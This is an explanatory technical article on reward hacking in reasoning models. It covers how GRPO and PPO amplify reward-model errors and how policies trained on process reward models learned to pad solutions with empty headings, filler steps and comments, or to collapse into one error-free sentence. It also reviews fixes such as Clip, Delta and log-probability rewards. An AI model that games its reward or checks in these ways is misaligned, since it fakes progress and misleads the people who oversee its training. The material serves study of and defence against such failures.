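# How reasoning models exploit errors in learned reward models

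## Learned rewards and how a policy finds their errors

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, its trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model being trained (the policy) produces responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring responses more probable. For an arithmetic problem, the scoring procedure can be a few lines of code that compare the answer with a key. A research summary or a piece of medical advice has no key, so developers usually replace human or expert judgement with a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to rate responses.

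Reward models make mistakes, and reinforcement learning moves a policy towards high scores whether or not those scores are accurate. When a policy happens to produce a bad response that the reward model overrates, training makes that response more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. The problem is older than reasoning models, but reasoning models also produce a long stretch of intermediate text, which some reward models score and others are not given.

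### From preference pairs to a reward model

Learned rewards became standard with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used since around 2022 to fit language models to human preferences. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. These comparisons are fairly easy to collect because people who would give the same answer very different scores can still agree on which of two answers is better. But the training update needs a number for each response.

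The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of annotators preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The reward model itself is generally a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the loss that its training minimises, averaged over all the annotated pairs:

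loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. A pair that the model scores two points apart adds 0.13 to the loss if the order is right and 2.13 if it is wrong, so most of the correction comes from pairs the model gets wrong.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The loss also does not separate the reason for a preference from whatever tends to accompany that reason. If the better answers in the data also had a confident tone and tidy formatting, the reward model can lower its loss by giving higher scores to answers with those features. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces many hacks to easy correlates like these, which persist when a single number has to summarise many different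 qualities.

Once the reward model exists, it takes the annotators' place and the policy trains against it. The standard objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over training prompts and the policy π's responses to them. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model π_ref, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on ordinary responses, so its scores are less reliable for responses very different from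 those, though how much the penalty protects against this in practice has to be measured.

### What a reward for reasoning reads

The reward model used in RLHF is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole response. For reasoning tasks, developers often train such a model on right-or-wrong labels instead of preferences, so its output estimates the probability that the solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the trace, given the problem and the previous steps, so in principle it can show where a solution goes wrong.

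Labels for a process reward model (PRM) are harder to obtain because someone has to decide where each step begins and ends, and what makes a step good. Liu and colleagues describe two main ways to judge a step. Some datasets record whether the step is correct, often from human annotation. Others have a model complete the solution many times from that step onwards and record the share of completions that reach the right answer. The two labels can disagree, since a logically valid step may not help solve the problem. Training with a PRM also requires a way to turn the list of step scores into a reward.

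A judge is a language model that reads a response and writes a verdict, and a program extracts the score from that verdict. The judge may have a reference answer for comparison, a rubric (a list of criteria), or only the prompt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to search for evidence and write research reports, uses a typical arrangement. The judge marks a report from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The marks are converted to numbers between 0 and 1, and their weighted average supplies the largest part of the reward. Smaller rewards for format, citation quality and tool use make up the rest.

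Rule-based checks have no learned part. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, or runs the policy's code against unit tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty checks, describes this as the method used to train most open reasoning models. Rules err too, but most of their errors on mathematics are rejections of correct answers. For example, a check that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In one comparison the paper reports, on the competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker produced 10.4 per cent false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model in the same role produced 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives.

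Given these figures, developers normally use an answer key when they have one and learned rewards when they don't. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that current practice uses deterministic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics with a judge for open-ended tasks, where results depend strongly on the judge's quality. RLHF still uses outcome reward models trained on preferences. PRMs are best established outside the training update, for choosing among candidate solutions, guiding a search or filtering data. Liu and colleagues find the advantage of PRMs less clear when they serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, and warn of severe hacking, which they connect with noisy step scores.

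These rewards also differ in how much of the response they use. An answer key is compared with only the final answer, so changing the trace can raise the score only by changing that answer, and a fluent but empty argument gains no reward by itself. A PRM scores the trace by design, so the policy can alter any sentence in it to gain reward. Developers choose which parts of the response to pass to an outcome reward model or a judge, so those terms alone don't establish which parts the policy can exploit.

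When only the answer is scored, a right answer earns full reward however the policy reached it, even by guessing. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a correct answer with flawed steps counts as a false positive depends on whether the designer meant to reward correct answers or valid reasoning. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,399 problems from a mathematics training set by the form of their answers and found that about 56 per cent had answers from a small, closed set, such as the integers from −100 to 100. The hazard from guessing is smaller than that share suggests, because weighting their hit rates for a random guess by the number of problems in each category gives an average of about 1.5 per cent. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time.

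### One accepted error in a group of eight

How much damage a single false positive does depends on the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each response with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced this network with something simpler in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common choice for reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group average. The result is the advantage of response i:

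A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

The numerator is the reward's difference from the group average. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The update then raises the probability of the response if A_i is positive and lowers it if A_i is negative, in proportion to the size of A_i. When the whole response gets a single reward, every token (word or word fragment) in the trace gets the same A_i, including tokens that didn't affect the score.

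When all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, a correct reward gives each of them 0. Each reward then equals the group mean, so the numerator of every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no gradient through the reward. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies hard questions as the most likely source of such groups, because the policy rarely produces a response that the check accepts.

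Now suppose that the reward model mistakenly accepts one of the eight wrong responses. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.331. The accepted response gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. Training therefore makes the accepted response more probable and the other seven less probable. The group has no correct response to counteract this, so what the policy learns from this problem depends entirely on the reward model's error.

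For rewards with two values, Wang and colleagues write the advantages in closed form, in their analysis of GRPO. With n⁺ accepted and n⁻ rejected responses, an accepted response gets √(n⁻/n⁺) and a rejected one −√(n⁺/n⁻). For a group of eight this gives:

| Accepted responses | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
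| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The only successful response in a group gets the largest weight. This is useful if the response is a rare piece of good reasoning and harmful if it is a rare slip by the reward model, but the formula treats both cases the same way. The lower rows describe a policy that has already learned to trigger the error. When seven responses use the trick and the eighth makes a genuine but unsuccessful attempt, the attempt gets −2.65. When all eight use the trick, the advantages are all zero again, so the reward no longer discourages it.

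The policy can still change when every advantage in a group is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that a KL term in the objective has its own gradient, which draws the policy towards the reference model even when the rewards are all equal. However, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits this term to encourage exploration. It uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one accepted and one rejected response. In the example, this filter discards the group if the reward is right about all eight responses and keeps it if the reward is wrong about one.

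A reward model can look accurate on average even though most of the responses it accepts on problems the policy rarely solves are wrong. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy solves 80 per cent of the time, about one accepted response in 200 is wrong. On a problem that the policy solves 1 per cent of the time, two-thirds of accepted responses are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 15 per cent of groups with eight wrong responses will contain at least one false positive.

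### Random errors, blind spots and reward hacking

A single misdirected update has little effect, but the effect of thousands depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, for a given true quality of the response, it doesn't depend on the prompt or on anything else about the response. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

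Random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it, as long as they are not too frequent. If a wrong response passes with probability ρ⁺ and a right one fails with probability ρ⁻, a right response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, a difference of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With false positives at 10 per cent and false negatives at 20 per cent, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect check, so right responses still earn more on average. In the group of eight, a random error raises the reward of one wrong response on this prompt and an unrelated one on the next. These errors don't push the policy in a consistent direction, so their effects largely cancel over many prompts.

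A blind spot is a systematic error in which the reward model scores a particular kind of response too high. For example, a judge might accept any response that begins with a certain phrase. Training on the first accepted response makes the phrase more probable, so the next groups contain more responses that begin with it. The judge accepts those too, and the updates add up because they all push the policy in the same direction. The false-positive rate measured before training soon understates the judge's errors, because the policy now produces more of the responses that the judge gets wrong. Controlled experiments with planted errors support this distinction between the two kinds of error.

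A policy can exploit a blind spot only if it produces the outputs that trigger it, because a phrase it never writes earns no reward, however generously the judge would score it. Exploitation therefore depends on the size of the error, how often the policy triggers it at the start of training, and the policy's ability to produce the trigger. Not every systematic error is a blind spot. For example, a rule that rejects correct answers in an unusual format withholds reward from good work but doesn't reward bad work.

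Some errors are present from the beginning because the reward model learned to score tone or layout. Others occur on types of output that were rare in its training data. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation eventually leads the policy to produce outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered. The score for these outputs depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

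To detect this exploitation, researchers compare the proxy score, which is used in training, with a gold score, which they trust more and use only for checking. The gold score may come from an answer key, a stronger model or human experts. A difference in level between the two scores means little by itself. If a reward model overrated every response to a prompt by the same amount, GRPO would cancel the error when it subtracted the group's mean reward. The harm comes from overrating some responses more than others, and it becomes visible over time.

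Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. The training curve cannot reveal it, because the proxy score also rises in a healthy run. In the same survey, Wang and colleagues also report a stricter definition, which requires the true reward to fall. The broader definition is more practical for reasoning models, because a policy may stop improving at mathematics long before it gets worse.

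The gold score is also only a stand-in for true quality, and the choice of gold score can determine which errors are detected. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains against a single verifier, checks its verdicts with a panel of judges from several model families, and counts the cases that only the training verifier approves. Even with a stronger verifier, judges who followed the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A gold score that used the same rubric would have shown an improvement. When the proxy and gold scores miss the same errors, both rise, and comparing them does not reveal the problem.

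## Summed step scores and padded solutions

The simplest way to turn a PRM's step scores into a reward is to add them up. But if no score can be negative, extra steps can always raise the total, whatever they contain. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of such a reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Their policy learned to pad its solutions, even though the reward also included a check against the answer key.

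### A PRM added to a correctness reward

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, trained with PPO on math problems from MathInstruct. The gold score was accuracy on the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The solutions were short compared with those of later reasoning models. For example, Gao and colleagues print a three-step solution from the model before PPO training.

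Every run used a correctness reward computed from the known answer. Some runs added a learned reward to it. With a PRM that gives step k a score s_k between 0 and 1, and with the coefficients from the paper, a solution earned

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K + 5 · Correct − 0.1 · log(π / π_ref)

where Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last term is the KL penalty. The PRM started from the same base model as the policy. To label its training data, a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, completed each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. This rule tests whether the solution can still be rescued. It does not test whether the step contributed anything, so a step that only restates the problem passes easily.

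The MATH results below are in per cent. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Correctness + summed PRM scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |

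After one pass through the training data, the policy trained on summed PRM scores solved fewer than half as many problems as it had before training. Its solutions became much longer and had many more steps, but the steps shrank until many were a single word or an emoji.

Adding the outcome reward model barely changed accuracy, solution length or step count compared with the run that used the correctness reward alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a model adds nothing when the true answer is available, because it only estimates the correctness that the reward already measures exactly. That is plausible, but it does not explain how an outcome reward model behaves without an answer key. They cite earlier work by Havrilla and colleagues in which PPO with a reward model alone made performance worse.

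### Why one more step always paid

In one printed example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy opens with five headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", and does none of the work they describe. The PRM scores them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, which add up to 4.78. Much later, the policy writes a circled numeral, the word "ready" and the word "nothing" as separate steps, which score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The return (the sum of all rewards for the solution) is 146.42. Since no step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5, the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

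This example has two different faults. The first is an ordinary false positive, because the PRM rated the empty headings as almost certainly correct. The second comes from summing the scores. The PRM correctly gave the later steps a low score of 0.13, but that is still positive, so a hundred such steps add 13 to the return, nearly three times what the five headings added. Thirty-nine such steps are enough to outweigh the 5 points for a right answer.

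A more accurate PRM would remove the first fault, but it would only weaken the second as long as its scores stayed above zero. At 0.01 per empty step, the policy would need 500 steps to make up for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues blame such hacking on noisy step scores, which explain the headings better than the padding.

PPO applies this incentive at every point in the solution because it credits each token with the rewards that come after it. Wherever the policy could stop, it can earn more step scores by continuing. Only the KL penalty and the limit on output length counteract this, and a KL coefficient of 0.1 was evidently too weak to matter.

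Gao and colleagues also tried standardising the PRM scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, and this delayed the collapse. Greedy accuracy was 29.66 per cent after the second epoch, began to fall sharply in the third, and was 12.36 per cent after the fifth.

### Clip and Delta

The paper proposes two repairs, both of which put a ceiling on what the step scores can contribute. Clip chooses a threshold η and gives step k the reward

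r_k = min(s_k − η, 0)

A step that scores at or above η gets 0, and a step below it gets a negative reward. No term is positive, so the sum can't exceed 0 however many steps there are. With η = 0.9, a value chosen here for illustration, the five headings get 0 and each empty step, scored at 0.13, gets −0.77, so a hundred empty steps add up to −77. Clip doesn't correct the PRM's mistake about the headings, but repeating that mistake no longer increases the total reward.

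Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. For a solution of K steps, the rewards are

r_k = s_k − s_{k+1} for k < K − 1

r_k = s_k for k = K − 1

r_k = 0 for k = K

The last step gets no PRM reward because the correctness reward already covers it. When the rewards from step k onwards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

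(s_k − s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} − s_{k+2}) + … + s_{K−1} = s_k

The PRM therefore contributes a total of s_1 to the whole solution, and s_1 cannot exceed 1. In the example, the five headings alone receive 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, which add up to 0.98. When a hundred empty steps, each scored 0.13, are added, the fifth heading receives 0.93 − 0.13 = 0.80, almost all the empty steps receive 0, and the total is still 0.98.

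| PRM contribution | Five headings | Five headings and 100 empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.78 | 17.78 |
| Clip with η = 0.9 | 0 | −77 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

However, the total does not determine what the policy learns at each step. Under Delta, PPO credits the tokens of step k with s_k plus the correctness reward, and the tokens of the last step with the correctness reward alone. If the answer is the same either way, an empty step that scores 0.13 therefore still gets 0.13 more credit than finishing at that point. This advantage no longer grows with the number of steps that follow, and it is small compared with the 5 points for a right answer.

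Applying Clip and then Delta reverses the sign, so with η = 0.9 an empty step is worth 0.77 less than finishing. In the comparison on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, this combination had the highest accuracy under greedy decoding, at 31.44 per cent, against 30.30 for Clip alone and 30.68 for Delta alone. The gaps are too small to show that the change of sign explains the higher accuracy, and Clip alone did best under sampling, with 28.40 per cent.

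### Tests with artificial repetition

Before the full training runs, Gao and colleagues tested the reward formulas by padding a sound solution by hand and comparing its return with that of the original. Their example was a word problem about dividing 220 baseball cards. In one version they added nonsense steps such as "Step done", in another they repeated a step from the middle, and in a third they repeated the closing sentence with the answer. A reward formula that gives any of these versions a higher return than the original encourages padding.

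The plain sum failed badly on the nonsense steps and on the repeated middle step. Clip and Delta kept the return down in both tests, and under Clip it fell with each added step.

The tests also covered two older remedies for overlong outputs. One, a length penalty, failed all three tests. It subtracts an amount from each step's score. The paper describes this amount as constant, but its formula subtracts k · c from the k-th step, so the deduction grows with each step. Either way, an extra step raises the return whenever its score exceeds the deduction. Under the formula with c = 0.01, a repeated step that scores 0.95 raises the return up to the 94th position. A penalty large enough to prevent this from the start would also make most legitimate steps lower the return.

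Length normalization divides the summed score by the number of steps, giving an average. Nonsense steps lower this average, from 0.96 to 0.17 in the earlier example, but steps that score above the average raise it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.8. Adding ten repetitions of a closing line that scores 0.95 raises it to about 0.92. In testing, length normalization failed in this way once there were enough repetitions.

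Gao and colleagues present the upper bound on the return as the key idea behind their two repairs. But an average of scores between 0 and 1 is also bounded, and it still fails, so a bound alone is evidently not enough. The policy must also gain no reward from adding a step that doesn't help solve the problem.

### Accuracy with the repaired reward

In the full runs, Gao and colleagues trained six Qwen models with the correctness reward alone and again with the clipped and differenced PRM scores added. Accuracy on MATH, in per cent:

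| Model (all Instruct versions) | Greedy, correctness only | Greedy, with PRM | Sampling, correctness only | Sampling, with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
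| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

None of these runs collapsed, which is the main result. The PRM improved accuracy modestly, by less than one point with greedy decoding and by 0.4 to 1.8 points with sampling. In one of the greedy comparisons, it lowered accuracy.

Sampling accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the strongest of the six models, rose from 52.76 per cent before training to 81.22 per cent after. This overstates the model's improvement because, according to a footnote, the untrained model tended to produce strange characters when sampled. Training with the correctness reward alone brought sampling accuracy to 79.95 per cent. Greedy accuracy barely changed, from 83.30 per cent before training to 83.38 per cent after. On GSM8K, a set of easier school-level problems, greedy accuracy was 95.60 per cent both times.

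The repairs turned a harmful addition into a slightly useful one, but an answer key was available throughout. The experiments do not cover cases without a key, where developers most need a PRM.

### What later work kept and replaced

Padding also occurred in larger models and in code generation. In the same month, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, reported a similar problem with a PRM that scores each line of a program. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a ByteDance model of similar size with PPO, on about 30,000 coding problems with unit tests. Their PRM learned from labels of +1 and −1, so bad lines could lower the reward, but the policy could still gain by adding lines with positive scores. When they normalized for length, the policy wrote superfluous comments instead, so they introduced a neutral label for such lines.

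The labelling rule helps explain the comments. Dai and colleagues labelled the beginning of a program as correct (+1) if any of 20 completions passed all the tests. A comment never makes a program impossible to complete, so adding one after sound code keeps the +1 label.

In mathematics too, allowing negative scores did not stop training on a summed reward from collapsing. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens and a PRM that could give wrong steps negative scores. Two runs summed the scores, one with answer keys for a tenth of the problems. Both collapsed at training step 25. By step 80 they averaged around 30 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 39.5 per cent for the untrained model.

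The sum caused harm here because it credited each step with the scores of later steps as well as its own. One nine-step response from the training run consists of three steps of planning followed by six of solution, some of them wrong. Leaving out the baseline, the planning steps received advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The fourth step, the first of the solution, had a good score of 0.90, but its advantage was −0.17 because it included the penalties for later mistakes. Such updates favour planning over solving, and the policy drifted towards responses that only planned. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum of the step scores.

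Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, still summed step scores but changed the scores being summed. They first reproduced the padding on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same 8,192-token limit and no answer key in the reward. Whether they used an ordinary PRM or a variant trained to rank neighbouring steps, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and almost entirely repetitive.

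Their own model estimates h_k, the probability that step k is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is log(1 − h_k). A probability is at most 1, so this logarithm is never positive. The rewards add up to

log(1 − h_1) + … + log(1 − h_K) = log[(1 − h_1) · … · (1 − h_K)]

and the product in brackets is the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. If the scores in the earlier example were values of 1 − h_k, the five headings would earn −0.23 and every empty step would cost another 2.04.

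Trained on this reward with no answer key, the policy reached 77.8 per cent on MATH-500, against 71.6 per cent with the ordinary PRM and 76.2 per cent with the answer key alone. On the 2024 AIME it scored 43.3 per cent, against 30.0 per cent with the key alone, a difference of four of the 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. That guarantee applies only when the terms are added to an original reward. Without an answer key there is none, and the policy maximises the PRM's estimate of the policy's correctness. The new form discourages padding but cannot protect against errors in that estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the logarithm in its process reward, and warns that a PRM can still teach a policy to sound correct if it rewards plausible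 steps over valid ones.

*Rewarding Progress* also uses differences, as Delta does in the 2024 paper. It proposes that the reward for a step should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the likelihood of reaching a correct answer. A filler step that leaves this likelihood unchanged would earn no reward. Delta subtracts in the opposite direction, taking the next score from the current one, so its total depends on the first step, whereas the total progress reward depends on how much the likelihood changes from start to end.

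A bounded total offers less protection under GRPO than these derivations suggest. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as agents in simulated environments, including household tasks described in text. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, a rule scored the prediction, and the reward was 0.1 times the change in that score. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, while completing a household task earned 10. Eleven runs with this reward still collapsed. In the household tasks, prediction accuracy approached 100 per cent while task success fell to about zero.

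The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the small prediction rewards are almost the only thing that varies, and the division magnifies them. Rewards of 0.01 and 0.03 then have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 3. When Wang removed only the division, task success returned to baseline. These runs used a rule-based signal rather than a learned PRM, but the same algebra applies to small PRM rewards. Gao and colleagues tested Delta only with PPO.

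Plain sums are also still used. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds up the step rewards from each point onwards, but counts only those that a separate verifier has confirmed, and weights the total against the outcome.

*Cliff* (2026) derives a condition, before training, under which padding a wrong solution cannot raise its total credit. Its method locates the first mistake in a wrong solution and can give the tokens before it a fraction λ of the credit that tokens in a correct solution receive, less an offset b. Lengthening the valid part then adds no credit if λ is at most b divided by the credit for a correct token. In practice b is about 0.05, so λ would have to be close to zero, and the main experiments set it to zero. According to the paper, the condition is stricter than necessary because a longer valid part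 can also be real progress on the problem. The formula cannot distinguish progress from padding, so that task falls to the judge that looks for the first mistake.

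## Process reward models that score the last or the weakest step

When a reward adds up a PRM's step scores, a policy can raise it by padding solutions with extra steps. Using only the last or lowest step score makes the reward independent of the number of steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy under each of these two rules. Both runs ended in reward hacking, and in one the policy stopped doing mathematics entirely.

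### What a single score rewards

Each rule suits what the PRM learned to predict. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates, after every step, the probability that the solution will succeed. The estimate after the final step takes account of all the earlier ones, so Tiwari and colleagues use it as the reward for a solution of K steps:

R = s_K

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned to locate the first wrong step. One wrong step can invalidate a solution, so the reward with this PRM is the lowest score:

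R = min(s_1, …, s_K)

Gao and colleagues printed a padded solution that shows how scoring only the last or weakest step differs from summing the step scores. It has five empty headings and filler steps scored at about 0.13.

| Reward | First heading alone | Five headings | Five headings and 100 empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.98 | 4.78 | 17.78 |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

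An extra step can never raise the reward when the reward is the lowest step score. If the reward is the last step's score, an extra step raises it only by scoring higher than the step before it, and the reward still can't exceed 1.

The first column shows a new weakness, which is that the policy gets the highest reward by writing one heading and stopping. When the reward is the minimum step score, each further step risks lowering it, and a response that makes no claims contains nothing for the PRM to mark as wrong. When the reward is the last step's score, the policy gains from anything that makes the end of a response resemble the end of a successful one.

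### Training on AIME problems

Tiwari and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US school competition. The PRM's score was the only reward, and they used accuracy on the same problems as the gold score.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent.

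With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so it's hard to call the PRM's score a mistake. The fault is in the rule, which treats a response without a wrong step as a solved problem. Once every response in a group is this sentence, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the reward no longer trains the policy away from it.

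Tiwari and colleagues had also used gradients to search for token strings that raise a PRM's score on flawed solutions. This attack failed on the Qwen PRM, but the policy still hacked that PRM in training.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model of this size can solve almost no AIME problems before training. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same 1.5B model in eight ways, most of them with an answer key, on easier mathematics problems and with outputs of at most 512 tokens. Every version scored either 0 or 3.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy might therefore have stayed about as flat even with a perfect reward. The Skywork run shows that the PRM's score can rise a long way without any gain in accuracy, but it can't show whether training damaged the policy, because accuracy on these problems had almost no room to fall. To detect damage,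 the gold score would have to include problems that the policy could solve at the start.

Besides having different scoring rules, the two runs used PRMs of different sizes, trained on different kinds of labels. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that scoring by the weakest step caused the collapse into one sentence or that scoring by the last step caused the elaborate solutions.

### The rephrasing test

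A higher score from the Skywork PRM could reflect better reasoning that still did not reach the right answer. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The policy had not trained on these problems. If it had gained its reward through better reasoning, the rewording should not change the score.

| Solutions | Mean PRM score |
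|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43 per cent of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style and the remaining 57 per cent to content.

It is generous to call the gain that remains after rewording "content". Rewording doesn't change the number of steps, their order or the equations, and a policy can make any of these look impressive without solving the problem. With accuracy near zero, the remaining gain may be as superficial as the part that vanished.

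The 43 per cent could also be too high, because rewording might lower the score of any solution and the comparison includes no reworded solutions from the untrained policy. The closest evidence is from another of the paper's tests, in which rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score of a larger, 7B Skywork PRM by 0.02 on average. If rewording has the same effect on the smaller PRM's scores, the share due to style falls only slightly, to 0.149 / 0.395, or 38 per cent.

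The gap between 0.02 and 0.169 is probably the more useful finding. On ordinary solutions, wording seems to have almost no effect on a Skywork PRM's scores. But training moves the policy towards whatever wording does affect them, and an average over ordinary solutions hardly reflects those cases. The two PRMs differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Conflicting results on altered solutions

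The test on ordinary solutions measured how each PRM's score changes when someone tampers with a solution or its question. Tiwari and colleagues started from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, and used GPT-4o to make the changes. Some kept the meaning, and a sound PRM should ignore them. Others broke the link between question and solution or added a false assumption, and these should lower the score sharply. The paper's summary statistics give these average changes for the two 7B PRMs:

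| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's main text describes the unrelated-question test differently. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with most of the changes near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely fails to detect it. From this the paper concludes that the two PRMs have opposite weaknesses. But in the statistics the Qwen PRM has the larger average fall. The Skywork PRM's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 15 per cent of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, and the text and the statistics can't both be right. The table may contain a copying error, since it gives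 the Skywork PRM exactly the same mean and standard deviation for an unrelated question and for a removed one.

The discrepancy affects two of the paper's conclusions. The first is that combining PRMs with complementary strengths might help, which depends on their weaknesses actually being opposite. The second is that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. Changing the numbers in the question doesn't change the solution's wording, so a pure fluency detector would give the solution the same score. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85, so on these figures it checks much more than style, although the policy still hacked it.

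PRMs sometimes give high scores to gross errors. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, show a solution whose third step requires x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The PRM gave the step a score of 0.973. This happened during a search among candidate solutions that involved no training, so no policy had learned to exploit the PRM.

### The minimum rule with a stronger policy

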